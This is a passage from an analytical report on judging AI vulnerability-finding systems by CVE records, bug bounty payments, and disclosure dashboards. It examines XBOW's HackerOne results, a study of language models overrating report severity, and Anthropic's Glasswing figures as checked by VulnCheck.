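Schloegel and colleagues provide better evidence on whether it matters who assigns a CVE. They collected 1,803 CVEs that academics claimed to have discovered in 304 papers, published at four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. At least two researchers checked how maintainers had responded to each one. For 274, the record was still reserved, so the CNA that assigned it was hidden. The table groups the other 1,529 by who assigned them. "Other third parties" are organisations besides MITRE that can assign identifiers for other people's software, and regular CNAs are mainly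 vendors that cover their own products.

| Assigned by | CVEs | Maintainers fixed or confirmed the flaw | No clear response | Maintainers objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | 626 | 408 (65%) | 182 (29%) | 36 (5.8%) |
| Other third parties | 398 | 282 (71%) | 103 (26%) | 13 (3.3%) |
| Regular CNAs | 505 | 499 (99%) | 3 (0.6%) | 3 (0.6%) |

Maintainers objected to about one in 17 of the CVEs that MITRE assigned, compared with one in 168 of those from regular CNAs. Much of this difference arises because a vendor that assigns a CVE to its own product has already accepted the flaw, so the figures don't show that vendors are better at recognising vulnerabilities. A CVE assigned by a vendor almost always has that vendor's agreement, while about a third of MITRE's came without it.

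The CVEs without a clear response may still be valid. Some concern software that nobody maintains any more, and for others the researchers couldn't find enough public information. But an evaluator shouldn't treat a missing reply as agreement. Some records note that the vendor never replied, and its developers may simply discard dubious AI-written reports, as Jeremy Stanley (2025) does for the open-source projects he works on.

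Even when a maintainer fixes a bug, the fix may not confirm the error described in its CVE record. Schloegel and colleagues cite a maintainer who fixed a memory leak but disagreed that the program also released the same memory twice, which would have been a more serious error. The bug still received a CVE, although the reporter had never called it a vulnerability.

For each CVE, evaluators should record who assigned it and whether the vendor confirmed the flaw. The raw data lists the CNA in the `assignerShortName` field, but evaluators usually have to search the vendor's advisories and code changes for confirmation. Suppose an AI system has 20 CVEs, of which vendors assigned eight and MITRE assigned 12, and vendors have confirmed five of MITRE's 12. Vendors have then confirmed 13 of the CVEs, and the other seven may have no support beyond the requester's claim. An evaluator should report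 these two numbers instead of a total of 20.

Excluding all 12 of MITRE's CVE records would be too strict. SQLite's developers don't assign CVEs, and when someone suggested that they become a CNA, Hipp replied that he already had enough process in his life. Third parties therefore assign every CVE for SQLite, including genuine ones such as CVE-2025-6965, a memory error that the developers fixed in June 2025.

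## What a bug bounty payment measures

The sponsor of a bug bounty pays for the reports it accepts, so it has a financial reason to check them first. MITRE paid nothing for the invented SQLite records it published, so a bounty payment looks like stronger evidence than a CVE record. The amount also gives some indication of how much a finding matters, which a CVE identifier doesn't. But sponsors set prices to protect their own products within a budget, so two equally good findings can earn very different amounts.

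### How a sponsor decides what to pay

A bounty programme publishes a scope that lists the products it covers and often some kinds of attack it excludes. A report outside that scope usually earns nothing, however serious the flaw. Triagers check whether an in-scope report describes a real vulnerability, and they reject reports for much the same reasons as maintainers do. Apple asks in its bounty guidelines for a working exploit and an explanation of what an attacker needs and gains. It also asks reporters to avoid long descriptions generated by AI tools. Findings made with AI remain eligible if the researcher has tested and verified them, according to *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026).

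Triagers also look for earlier reports of the same flaw, because programmes generally pay only the first reporter. If the flaw is new, they rate its severity and look up the payment in a table. The sponsor still has some discretion and can, for example, decide that a valid finding doesn't deserve a reward.

Suppose an online shop pays $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for a medium one and $10,000 for a high one. Five researchers submit equally good reports, each describing the same kind of flaw, which lets a customer read other people's invoices by changing a number in the web address.

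| Where the researcher found the mistake | Payment |
|---|---|
| In the main shop, reported first | $10,000 |
| In the main shop, reported a day after somebody else | $0 |
| On a supplier's website, which the scope excludes | $0 |
| On a page that reveals only order dates, rated medium | $2,000 |
| At a charity that accepts reports but doesn't pay for them | $0 |

All five researchers showed the same skill, and the one who was a day late found the same flaw that earned another researcher $10,000. Scoring them by payment would mostly measure their timing and choice of target.

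Outsiders can seldom check whether a report was really a duplicate, because the earlier report is private. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) collects complaints from the security researchers who publish as Mysk. They reported a macOS flaw to Apple in October 2025, and Apple fixed it in March 2026. The flaw has a CVE, CVE-2026-28910, but Apple told them after five months that it had treated their report as a duplicate, and it paid them nothing. Mysk found it hard to believe that two people had independently reported such an old flaw at about the same time. Such overlaps are more likely now that many people run the same AI tools on the same code, but nobody outside Apple can confirm whether this was one.

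Mysk also described a case in which payment depended on Apple's discretion. Apple's Passwords app was downloading website icons over an unencrypted connection. By their account, Apple first said this wasn't an issue, then agreed to fix it after a long discussion, and then said their work didn't meet its criteria for a bounty. They have stopped submitting flaws to Apple's programme, so any later findings won't appear in its payments either.

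### Turning prices into a benchmark

BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark, used bounty prices without submitting anything to a bounty programme. Its tasks came from real flaws that programmes had already paid for, and an AI agent that succeeded at a task got credit for the original bounty amount. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks that cover exploiting and patching flaws as well as finding them. Scoring in dollars gives more weight to the flaws that sponsors cared about most, and people outside the field can understand the result.

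The drawback is that a few flaws with large bounties can make up most of the total. Suppose a benchmark has one flaw with a $30,000 bounty and nine with $500 bounties. An AI system that finds only the $30,000 flaw scores 87% of the possible $34,500, while one that finds only the other nine scores 13%. Either system might be the better choice, depending on what the user wants to protect, but the dollar score doesn't show that the second found nine times as many flaws.

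Bug bounty payments vary widely. Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each, but several individual reports earned $500,000. Its top award is now $2 million.

Prices also change over time, partly because of AI. In an interview titled *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague expects routine findings to become harder to earn money from, because programmes have less reason to pay for bugs that automated tools find easily. A flaw worth $2,000 when a benchmark was built may be worth much less a year later, even though it is no easier for a given AI system to find. Dollar scores from 2025 therefore depend on that year's prices as well as its models. HoF-Bench, which AISLE published in July 2026, instead counts how many known CVEs a system can rediscover.

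### XBOW's climb up the HackerOne leaderboard

In 2025 XBOW tested its AI system on live bug bounty programmes to see how it would perform without access to source code, on targets the company hadn't built. HackerOne ranks reporters by the reputation they gain from accepted reports, and by June XBOW's system was first in the US ranking.

XBOW's AI system had considerable human help. Staff helped turn the programmes' written rules into a list of permitted targets, and the company built software to choose the most promising ones and group near-identical websites. One programme that didn't allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. HackerOne's policy on automated tools also required XBOW's security team to review each finding before submission. XBOW doesn't say how many findings its staff held back, so the results describe the AI system and its reviewers together.

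XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The categories it published add up to 1,044:

| Status in June 2025 | Reports | Share of 1,044 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged: acknowledged but not resolved | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

The programmes had resolved or acknowledged 433 reports, which is 41% of the total and 49% of the 886 with a verdict. If every duplicate matched a valid report, the AI system was right in 641 of the 886, or 72%. The true figure could be higher, because many of the reports marked informative went to programmes that excluded flaws in third-party software or certain kinds of attack. XBOW wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which is inconsistent with its own figures.

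Most of the 303 acknowledged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which invite reports but normally don't pay for them. An evaluator who counted only payments would have missed much of what XBOW's system got right. XBOW also reported that in the previous 90 days programme owners had rated 54 submissions critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. That total of 885 is about twice the number of reports the programmes had ever resolved or acknowledged. Many of the rated reports must therefore have been duplicates, informative or still undecided, so a critical rating doesn't mean that the programme accepted the report.

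The ranking is good evidence that an AI system with human reviewers could find many flaws that companies wanted to hear about. It is weaker evidence that the system was more skilled than the people ranked below it because, unlike them, it could scan thousands of web applications at once.

In August 2025 XBOW's system reached first place worldwide on HackerOne's leaderboard for the second quarter. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, announced that the company would stop pursuing the ranking and concentrate on testing customers' software before release, when flaws earn no bounties. In a HackerOne survey of researchers that Sprague cites, 85% of respondents said they were building their AI skills, and 68% said AI had led them to pursue more complex bugs with higher bounties. A high place on the leaderboard no longer distinguishes AI systems from human researchers, most of whom probably use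 AI.

### How a report's wording changes its severity rating

A bounty often depends on severity, so reporters have a reason to make a flaw sound dangerous. In *Narratives Mislead* (October 2026), Feng, Li and Zhang examined how this affects AI models that rate reports. They collected 4,281 published reports from HackerOne and from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. They used most of these for training and tested eight language models on 240 Huntr reports with CVSS ratings that the vendor and the reporter had agreed on during triage.

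The best model with ordinary prompting chose the agreed severity level for just under 50% of the reports. Answering "medium" every time would have scored 39%. Further training raised one small model's score to 56%, but that score is inflated because the researchers chose the model's settings using the same 240 reports.

The wrong ratings were mostly too high. Every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45% of the reports too high, and the worst rated 91% too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

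To see why, Feng and colleagues read the models' explanations for four reports. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and gave planting a login key as an example of what the attacker could do. The flaw itself revealed no data, so the agreed rating for loss of confidentiality was "none". Every model that gave a usable answer rated it "high", treating a possible next step of the attack as if it had happened. The models also tended to assume the worst when a report left out a detail. The researchers point out that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, while a low score requires some assurance that nothing worse is possible, which reports rarely provide.

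GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two of the strongest models in the main test, are old by now, so the 50% shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of current ones. But the researchers also tried a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. One was about a website that let users change their e-mail address without entering a password. Opus reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. The researchers had another copy of a model rewrite the report under fixed headings that separated what the reporter had observed from what the reporter said might follow. Opus then gave a lower score. The flaw ended up with five different ratings:

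| Source of the rating | CVSS score | Level | Bounty at the imaginary shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and reporter on Huntr | 8.1 | High | $10,000 |
| Opus, original report | 6.1 | Medium | $2,000 |
| Opus, rewritten report | 4.2 | Medium | $2,000 |
| NVD | 3.5 | Low | $500 |
| Opus, earlier rewrite stating that the reporter claimed no takeover | 2.4 | Low | $500 |

The last column shows prices from the online shop's price table. The flaw is the same in every row, but the price varies by a factor of 20. Between the two rewrites, a remark about what the reporter hadn't claimed was enough to move the score across a boundary.

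Four reports are too few to show how often this happens. The human ratings are also a questionable standard, since the Huntr and NVD scores differed for three of the four. When rating the e-mail flaw, the vendor and the reporter themselves counted the account takeover that nobody had claimed. Reporters gain from a higher rating and sponsors save money with a lower one, so an agreed rating is partly negotiated. If reporters usually win, agreed ratings are too high, and the models' ratings were even further from the truth than the study suggests.

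The study covers severity, not acceptance, so it doesn't give a rate of wrongly rejected reports, but it suggests how some could occur. If a programme sorts its queue with a model that overrates trivial flaws, a serious flaw in a soberly written report may wait behind them and go unreviewed if the triagers run out of time.

### Google's freeze

Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026 in its bounty programme for its own open-source software, which includes the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" of them were not valid. Google hasn't given a figure for that majority. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

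Google still considers reports submitted before the freeze, and it accepts some reports about code that affects its cloud products. It also still accepts reports about the supply chain, the systems that build and deliver the software, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). Another Google programme pays for security improvements to its open-source projects, so someone who finds a flaw might earn money by fixing it.

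A researcher who finds a real vulnerability in Angular today may get no bounty, however good the report is. As with curl's break in July, the lack of a bounty is a missing verdict rather than a rejection. The freeze stops more good reports than a filter would, because it applies to careful researchers as well as people who send slop.

GitHub took a milder approach in July 2026 by splitting its bounty into public and private programs (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Arrangements like this let a sponsor give more attention to researchers it already trusts. A new AI system has no record of past reports, so its correct findings may get less attention than the same findings from a well-known researcher.

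### The macOS flaw in Apple's queue

In June 2026, Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once, with a 30-day wait for those who reach the limit, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit at any time.

The cap affected Bynario, a security company with seven staff that had reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) says that in 2026 Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in three weeks, and that Apple's system blocked the first five it tried to report. 9to5Mac says instead that Bynario had already reported five when it was blocked. Apple contacted the company after the *Financial Times* took up the story.

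Apple received a report of CVE-2026-43760, the macOS flaw named in the articles, and fixed it, so headlines that said it had been lost or had gone unreported were exaggerated. The flaw affected Screen Sharing, which lets someone control a Mac from another computer, and an attacker who knew a certain password could use it to take over the whole machine. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported*, writes that the cap delayed the report and that Apple fixed the flaw on 27 July. According to the timeline in Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords*, Bynario and others reported it before that date. The cap may have delayed the report by some weeks. The $200,000 in some headlines was a black-market estimate for one of Bynario's exploits, possibly not the one for this flaw.

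Even so, the cap limits anyone who finds many real flaws quickly. A team with 50 good findings has to choose which to send, ask for a higher limit, or wait. Counts of accepted or paid reports will therefore understate how many flaws the most productive AI systems find, unless the evaluator also knows how many findings were ready to send.

One Screen Sharing flaw did go unreported, but not because of Apple's cap. Pedro Vilaça, who specialises in reverse-engineering macOS, had found a way to get in without a password and had not told Apple. The update of 27 July fixed this flaw too, perhaps by accident. Fitzl notes in *Inside the screensharingd bugs* that Apple hasn't given it a CVE identifier. The flaw was more dangerous than the one that made headlines, yet it doesn't appear in payments or CVE records.

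On 6 August Apple fixed another way to bypass the password, CVE-2026-65400, and credited Bynario. Attackers had used it to install cryptocurrency miners on Macs. CISA raised the flaw's severity score from 7.1 to 9.8 on 14 August, according to Tanium's *Critical macOS Screen Sharing Authentication Bypass*, and Bynario's *AI Vulnerability Detection & Remediation* lists it at 10.0. A sponsor that based its bounties on CISA's score would have rated the flaw high before 14 August and critical afterwards.

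### What the platforms' figures leave out

HackerOne's figures look much better than the news from Google and Apple. Sprague told Zorz that payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, and that they rose faster in the third quarter. Valid "AI vulnerability reports" rose 222%, which in context means reports of flaws in AI products, not reports written by AI.

None of these figures gives the share of submissions that were valid, and payouts can rise while that share falls. If valid reports rose by 26% while total submissions doubled, a valid share of 30% would fall to about 19%. Payouts can also rise because sponsors pay more per report or because more companies join. HackerOne makes its money from bounty programmes, so it has an incentive to stress growth. In the dataset of Zheng and colleagues, 86% of reports are valid, but the dataset covers only reports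 that programmes chose to publish, so that figure can't stand in for the share among all submissions.

Platforms have also begun to use AI to sort reports. HackenProof, which runs bounties for cryptocurrency projects, handles 70% of its submissions without a human and aims for 85% by the end of 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). If such a system wrongly rejects a report, no person may ever look at it. Suppose a platform receives 200 valid reports and software alone decides on 70% of them. If it rejects 10% of those 140 reports, 14 real vulnerabilities will be missing from the record.

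### How far to trust a payment

A large payment is strong evidence that a finding is real. The sponsor knows its own product, would rather not pay, and usually tries the exploit before paying. Chrome paid $20,000 for one of the V8 flaws in SEC-bench Pro after the researchers had turned a crash into a working attack. Apple goes further with a system of flags that lets researchers demonstrate objectively what an attack achieves and get paid sooner. Payments based on these flags depend much less on anyone's opinion of the report.

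A refusal to pay a bounty is hard to interpret. A maintainer who accepts a report has to do some work, but a sponsor also has to pay, so it has an additional reason to find that the report is a duplicate or falls outside the rules. A sponsor can also change the rules. According to a TechSpot headline, AMD changed its rules and denied a researcher a $10,000 bounty after taking 124 days to fix the flaw.

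Bounty prices also reflect the sponsor's interests more than the public's. A shop may pay a lot to learn of a flaw that lets customers claim the same refund twice, although the flaw endangers nobody else. A flaw in a free library that millions of people depend on may earn nothing because no one sponsors a bounty for it. curl, for example, has had no bounty since January 2026. An AI system may therefore earn little because the software it works on has no bounty.

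Bounties also affect the reports that evaluators want to measure. If an AI-written report costs a dollar to produce and an accepted one earns $500, the sender makes a profit even if triagers reject 399 of every 400. At half an hour per rejection, the sponsor loses about 200 hours for each valid finding. Caps and reputation scores discourage bad reports but also hold back some good ones. Higher payments attract both skilled researchers and people who are guessing. A low share of valid reports in a generous programme is therefore weak evidence about the AI systems that careful people use.

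An evaluator who uses payments should treat each one as evidence for the finding and record why each unpaid report earned nothing. A report outside the program's scope, for example, needs someone else to judge it. Only reports that triagers examined and found wrong should count against the AI system.

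## Anthropic's figures from candidate finding to published fix

Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software, a much larger record than XBOW's single table of verdicts on about 1,000 reports. The dashboard gives a total for each stage from first suspicion to released fix. Different people make the decision at each stage, and nobody has yet judged most of the findings.

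The dashboard grew out of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Mythos for finding flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla's figure of 271 Firefox vulnerabilities is also a partner's own count. The dashboard covers only Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, so these numbers shouldn't be added to or compared with the dashboard's figures.

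### Which figures are parts of others

Anthropic (2026) released the first version of the dashboard on 22 May. The latest is from 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
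| Reported to maintainers without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| **Total reported to maintainers** | **1,596** | **5,087** |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| CVEs and GitHub advisories | 88 patched findings had one | 733 identifiers |

Anthropic calls the reported findings "disclosed". Coopersmith (2026) points out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that this means Anthropic has told the maintainers, not the public.

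The valid findings are a subset of the reviewed ones, and the patched findings are a subset of the reported ones. But most of the reported findings (1,129 of 1,596 in May) aren't among the valid ones, because Anthropic sent them to maintainers without the firms' review.

The last row counts different things in the two versions. In May, Anthropic counted how many of the 97 patched findings had a CVE or a GitHub Security Advisory, which is a notice with its own identifier that a project publishes through GitHub. In November, it counted all the identifiers, 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories, whether or not a patch existed. One finding can have both, so there can be more identifiers than patches. The May totals also cover only Mythos, while the November totals include other Claude models.

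In May, Anthropic also published separate figures for severe findings:

- Mythos rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates high or critical.
- Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these 6,202.
- They judged 1,587 of the 1,752 valid (90.6%).
- They confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 as high or critical (62.4%).

Each number in the list is a subset of the one above it, but the 1,596 reports and 97 patches don't belong in that sequence because they cover all levels of severity. Anthropic estimated that 530 of the reports were about high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of those. The 530 aren't a subset of the 1,094 either, because Anthropic used Claude's own severity rating for reports that nobody had reviewed.

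### Candidates without a verdict

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. By November the firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers unreviewed. The remaining 28,000 or so don't count as rejections, because neither the firms nor the maintainers had judged them.

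The firms' verdicts are weak evidence about those 28,000, because Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most severe. In May it nevertheless projected that Mythos had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, by applying the firms' rate of 62.4% to all 6,202 severe candidates. This assumes that the reviewed candidates were typical of the rest. Anthropic doesn't describe them as a random sample, and if its staff sent the most convincing ones to the firms first, the projection is too high. There is even less reason to apply the 90.6% to the 16,817 candidates that Mythos rated medium or low.

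### Reviewers hired by Anthropic

Six outside security firms review the findings. They reproduce each flaw, decide whether it is real, rate its severity, and write a report for the maintainers. By May, Anthropic's staff had also assessed a few of the severe findings.

Anthropic hires the firms to judge its own product, which gives them a reason to be generous. They also have a reason to be strict, because they write the reports and an invalid one would embarrass them in front of maintainers who are tired of low-quality reports. The dashboard doesn't show the terms of payment, which matter because a firm paid for each confirmed flaw would have a stronger incentive to confirm flaws than one paid by the hour.

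The firms' definition of a true positive is also broad. Anthropic includes real bugs that were already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix because the threat model excludes them or the faulty code is hard to reach. A firm could therefore count a crash that needs a hostile configuration file as a true positive, even though curl's maintainers would call it an ordinary bug. Anthropic says it counts these bugs because the firms give their verdicts before maintainers see the reports. It also warns that the firms sometimes make mistakes, and describes the true-positive count as only one proxy for impact.

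Claude's findings may have improved, but the rise from 90.8% to 94.2% doesn't establish that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) includes the totals for 26 August, when the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and judged 4,576 valid, leaving 432 unconfirmed. By November the firms had reviewed more findings, but only 367 were unconfirmed. At least 65 findings must therefore have been reclassified as valid or dropped from the count. Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from some of its other totals that autumn, and may have done something similar here.

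The severity ratings have a similar problem. In November, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, and 88% of the ratings matched. Claude had rated 1,430 of the findings high or critical, and the firms rated 1,373 of those (96%) high or critical too. In May, the firms had confirmed only 1,094 of the 1,587 valid findings (69%) as high or critical.

Claude may have become better at judging severity, but selection probably explains part of the difference. The November comparison includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports severe ones first. A finding that a firm lowers to medium is therefore less likely to be included.

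Maintainers disagree with Claude much more often. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and that Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. Maintainers usually give a rating in a published advisory, so they had accepted most of these flaws.

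### What an acknowledgement means

After the firms' review, volunteer maintainers usually make the next decision. Anthropic chooses which findings they see, and as of November, 63% of the counted reports had reached them without the firms' review. In May, Anthropic wrote that it sent unreviewed reports when maintainers asked for them. Its current description gives such requests as only one of the circumstances in which it does this.

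The number of unreviewed reports has gone down as well as up. EconoTimes quotes Anthropic as saying on 8 October that maintainers had received nearly 5,000 of them, but the November total was 3,225. Anthropic had found that many of its reports duplicated others of its own, and it stopped counting the duplicates and some reports it had withdrawn. The new total is a better count of distinct findings, but it understates how much maintainers had to read, because they had already received the duplicates.

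A finding counts as acknowledged once the maintainer has responded to the report. The response could be thanks, a question or a rejection, so the maintainer may not have accepted an acknowledged finding. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the reports in May and 71% in November. Anthropic says that maintainers are receiving more security reports than before, which would explain slower replies. It doesn't publish the number of reports that maintainers rejected, so nobody can calculate their acceptance rate.

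### Reports without a patch

By November, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, or 12%. The dashboard doesn't break down the other 4,458. Some maintainers are still working on a fix, or haven't opened the report. Others have decided that the report is wrong, or that the bug is real but not worth fixing. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes, because it depends on Claude to find those released without an advisory.

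Based on the totals, at least 3,006 findings had a response but no known patch, and between 823 and 1,452 had neither. The second figure is a range because Anthropic counts a patch even if the maintainer never replied, so some of the 1,452 findings without a reply may have been patched.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, it was probably undercounting fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. High- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes bugs that are still unpatched, so it makes the process look faster than it is.

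The recency of the reports is now a weaker explanation for the lack of fixes. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity findings were still undisclosed after its 90-day publication deadline. Anthropic gave the maintainers of those projects another 30 days. Some of the flaws may be hard to fix, and some of the reports may never have reached anyone with time to read them.

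Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than the firms' verdicts, though a slower one. But it counts any patch that appears after it sent the report, even though someone else may have reported the same bug. Garrity identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. The AI system was right about those bugs, but users would have received the fixes without it.

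### VulnCheck's check of the ledger

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has repeatedly compared it with the dashboard and with public CVE records. The November ledger had 7,349 entries:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
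| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

VulnCheck judged these numbers harshly. Anthropic had announced 37,966 findings, but only 217 were marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. There were almost eight times as many duplicates as fixes.

The comparison with 37,966 is unfair because it treats every unchecked candidate as a vulnerability that should already be fixed. The figure of 15 new fixes comes from the ledger, whereas the dashboard's count of patched findings rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. Anthropic may mark a ledger entry as fixed only when it reveals the details, some time after the patch. That would explain the gap, but outsiders still can't use the ledger to confirm about 400 of the patches.

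Each of the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. They are evidence that Claude often reports one bug several times and that Anthropic was slow to notice. VulnCheck instead interprets them as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. Such overlaps do happen, and Anthropic now says they are becoming more common, but these duplicates aren't evidence of them.

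VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2% figure because of the many duplicates and withdrawals. Duplicates don't contradict the figure, since Anthropic counts them as true positives, but withdrawals might if Anthropic retracted findings that the firms had confirmed. A withdrawal can also mean that the issue was already known or that Anthropic edited the entry, and the firms may never have reviewed some of the withdrawn findings.

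The news article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) mistakenly describes the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as validated vulnerabilities. Most of them can't have been validated, because Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of its reports without having the firms check them.

VulnCheck tracks the last stage independently. Its list had 442 CVEs that Garrity attributes to Anthropic, nearly twice the 230 on the dashboard and about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026 by early November. Garrity also searches CVE records, GitHub advisories and Linux kernel changes, so the list can include work that Anthropic leaves out of its ledger. Such counts depend heavily on how CVEs are attributed. In April, VulnCheck found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic, of which 40 credited its researchers and only one named Glasswing.

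Attackers had used two of the 442 flaws, according to VulnCheck. That count is weak evidence of whether the findings were correct or serious, because Anthropic reports flaws privately to prevent attacks.

Anthropic was clearly responsible for other discrepancies. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) noted in June that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE in the original Glasswing announcement. The ledger also gave CVE numbers for only 14 of its 27 fixed findings, although all 27 had been assigned one. CVE-2026-4747 is now on Anthropic's list. Garrity also complained that Anthropic gives severity levels without the CVSS ratings behind them. The dashboard still omits those ratings, so outsiders can't see why Claude and the maintainers disagree about severity.

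### The withheld details

For most entries in the ledger, outsiders can't see which project has the flaw or what the flaw is. Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He found something "fishy" in the data and thought it weird that almost none of the flaws had patches.

Anthropic keeps details of flaws secret because attackers could use them before users have a fix. It has followed the usual industry practice of publishing 90 days after reporting a flaw or about 45 days after a patch. The risk of attack justifies withholding details of any flaw that is still open, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic withholds totals that would help no attacker, such as how many reports maintainers have rejected.

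Schneier also wrote that Mythos isn't better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but gave no evidence for this in the post. One reader replied that nobody could know without the missing data. The secrecy makes Anthropic's claims harder to refute as well as to confirm.

The ledger partly addresses this objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code calculated from the finding's full text. Nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash, but changing a single letter of the text would change the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the finding, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text is the same. The hashed text includes the severity ratings recorded at the time, so Anthropic can't quietly lower an exaggerated rating later.

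A hash can't show that a finding is correct, since a description of an invented flaw can be hashed too. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which normally excludes those the firms rejected. Even after Anthropic publishes every entry, outsiders won't be able to recalculate the 94.2%, because most of the invalid findings will be missing.

For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will shorten the wait before publication from 90 days to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. It argues that 90 days made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months, but that another model can now find the same bug. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will aim to involve an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, and it will publish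 at the deadline even if the maintainer never replies. Other researchers could then judge these unanswered findings.

### The 90.6% and maintainers' acceptance rates

Anthropic's true-positive rate of 90.6% and a project's acceptance rate measure different things, although VulnCheck cites curl's verdicts as a reason to doubt Anthropic's rate. The curl project accepted 11% of the claims from Anthropic's OSS Scanner.

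The firms reviewed findings from a programme that had scanned more than 1,000 projects, many of which may have had less scrutiny than curl. The 90.6% also covers only findings that Mythos rated high or critical, while OSS Scanner rated all but one of curl's 45 claims LOW. The firms counted a real bug as valid even if the maintainers were unlikely to treat it as a security problem. The closest figure from curl is the 91% of claims that described a real problem, although the similarity may be a coincidence.

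Suppose a firm reviews 100 findings and judges 90 to be real. Anthropic sends those 90 to maintainers. The maintainers already know about 10, their threat models exclude 20, and another 15 are too harmless to count as vulnerabilities, so they accept the remaining 45. The firm's true-positive rate is 90% and the maintainers' acceptance rate is 50%, even though both agree that all 90 bugs are real. The maintainers' rate is also calculated from 90 findings instead of 100, because the firm has already removed the 10 that were wrong.

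To find out how reliable the firms are, an evaluator would need maintainers' verdicts on the same findings. Anthropic could publish these verdicts for the 1,862 reviewed findings it has reported, with separate counts for duplicates, ordinary bugs, wrong reports and unanswered reports.

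## Benchmarks and studies that use CVE records as labels

Maintainers' verdicts on most of Anthropic's findings are private, but anyone can download the CVE catalogue, so researchers often use its records instead. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of the field, describes public vulnerability records as the dominant ground truth. Some researchers use the records as the correct answers when testing whether an AI system can find known flaws. Others count them to see whether discoveries rose after an event such as a new model's release. Both uses are affected by the catalogue's weaknesses, including CNAs' different standards and the occasional record of an invented flaw.

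### How AISLE built HoF-Bench

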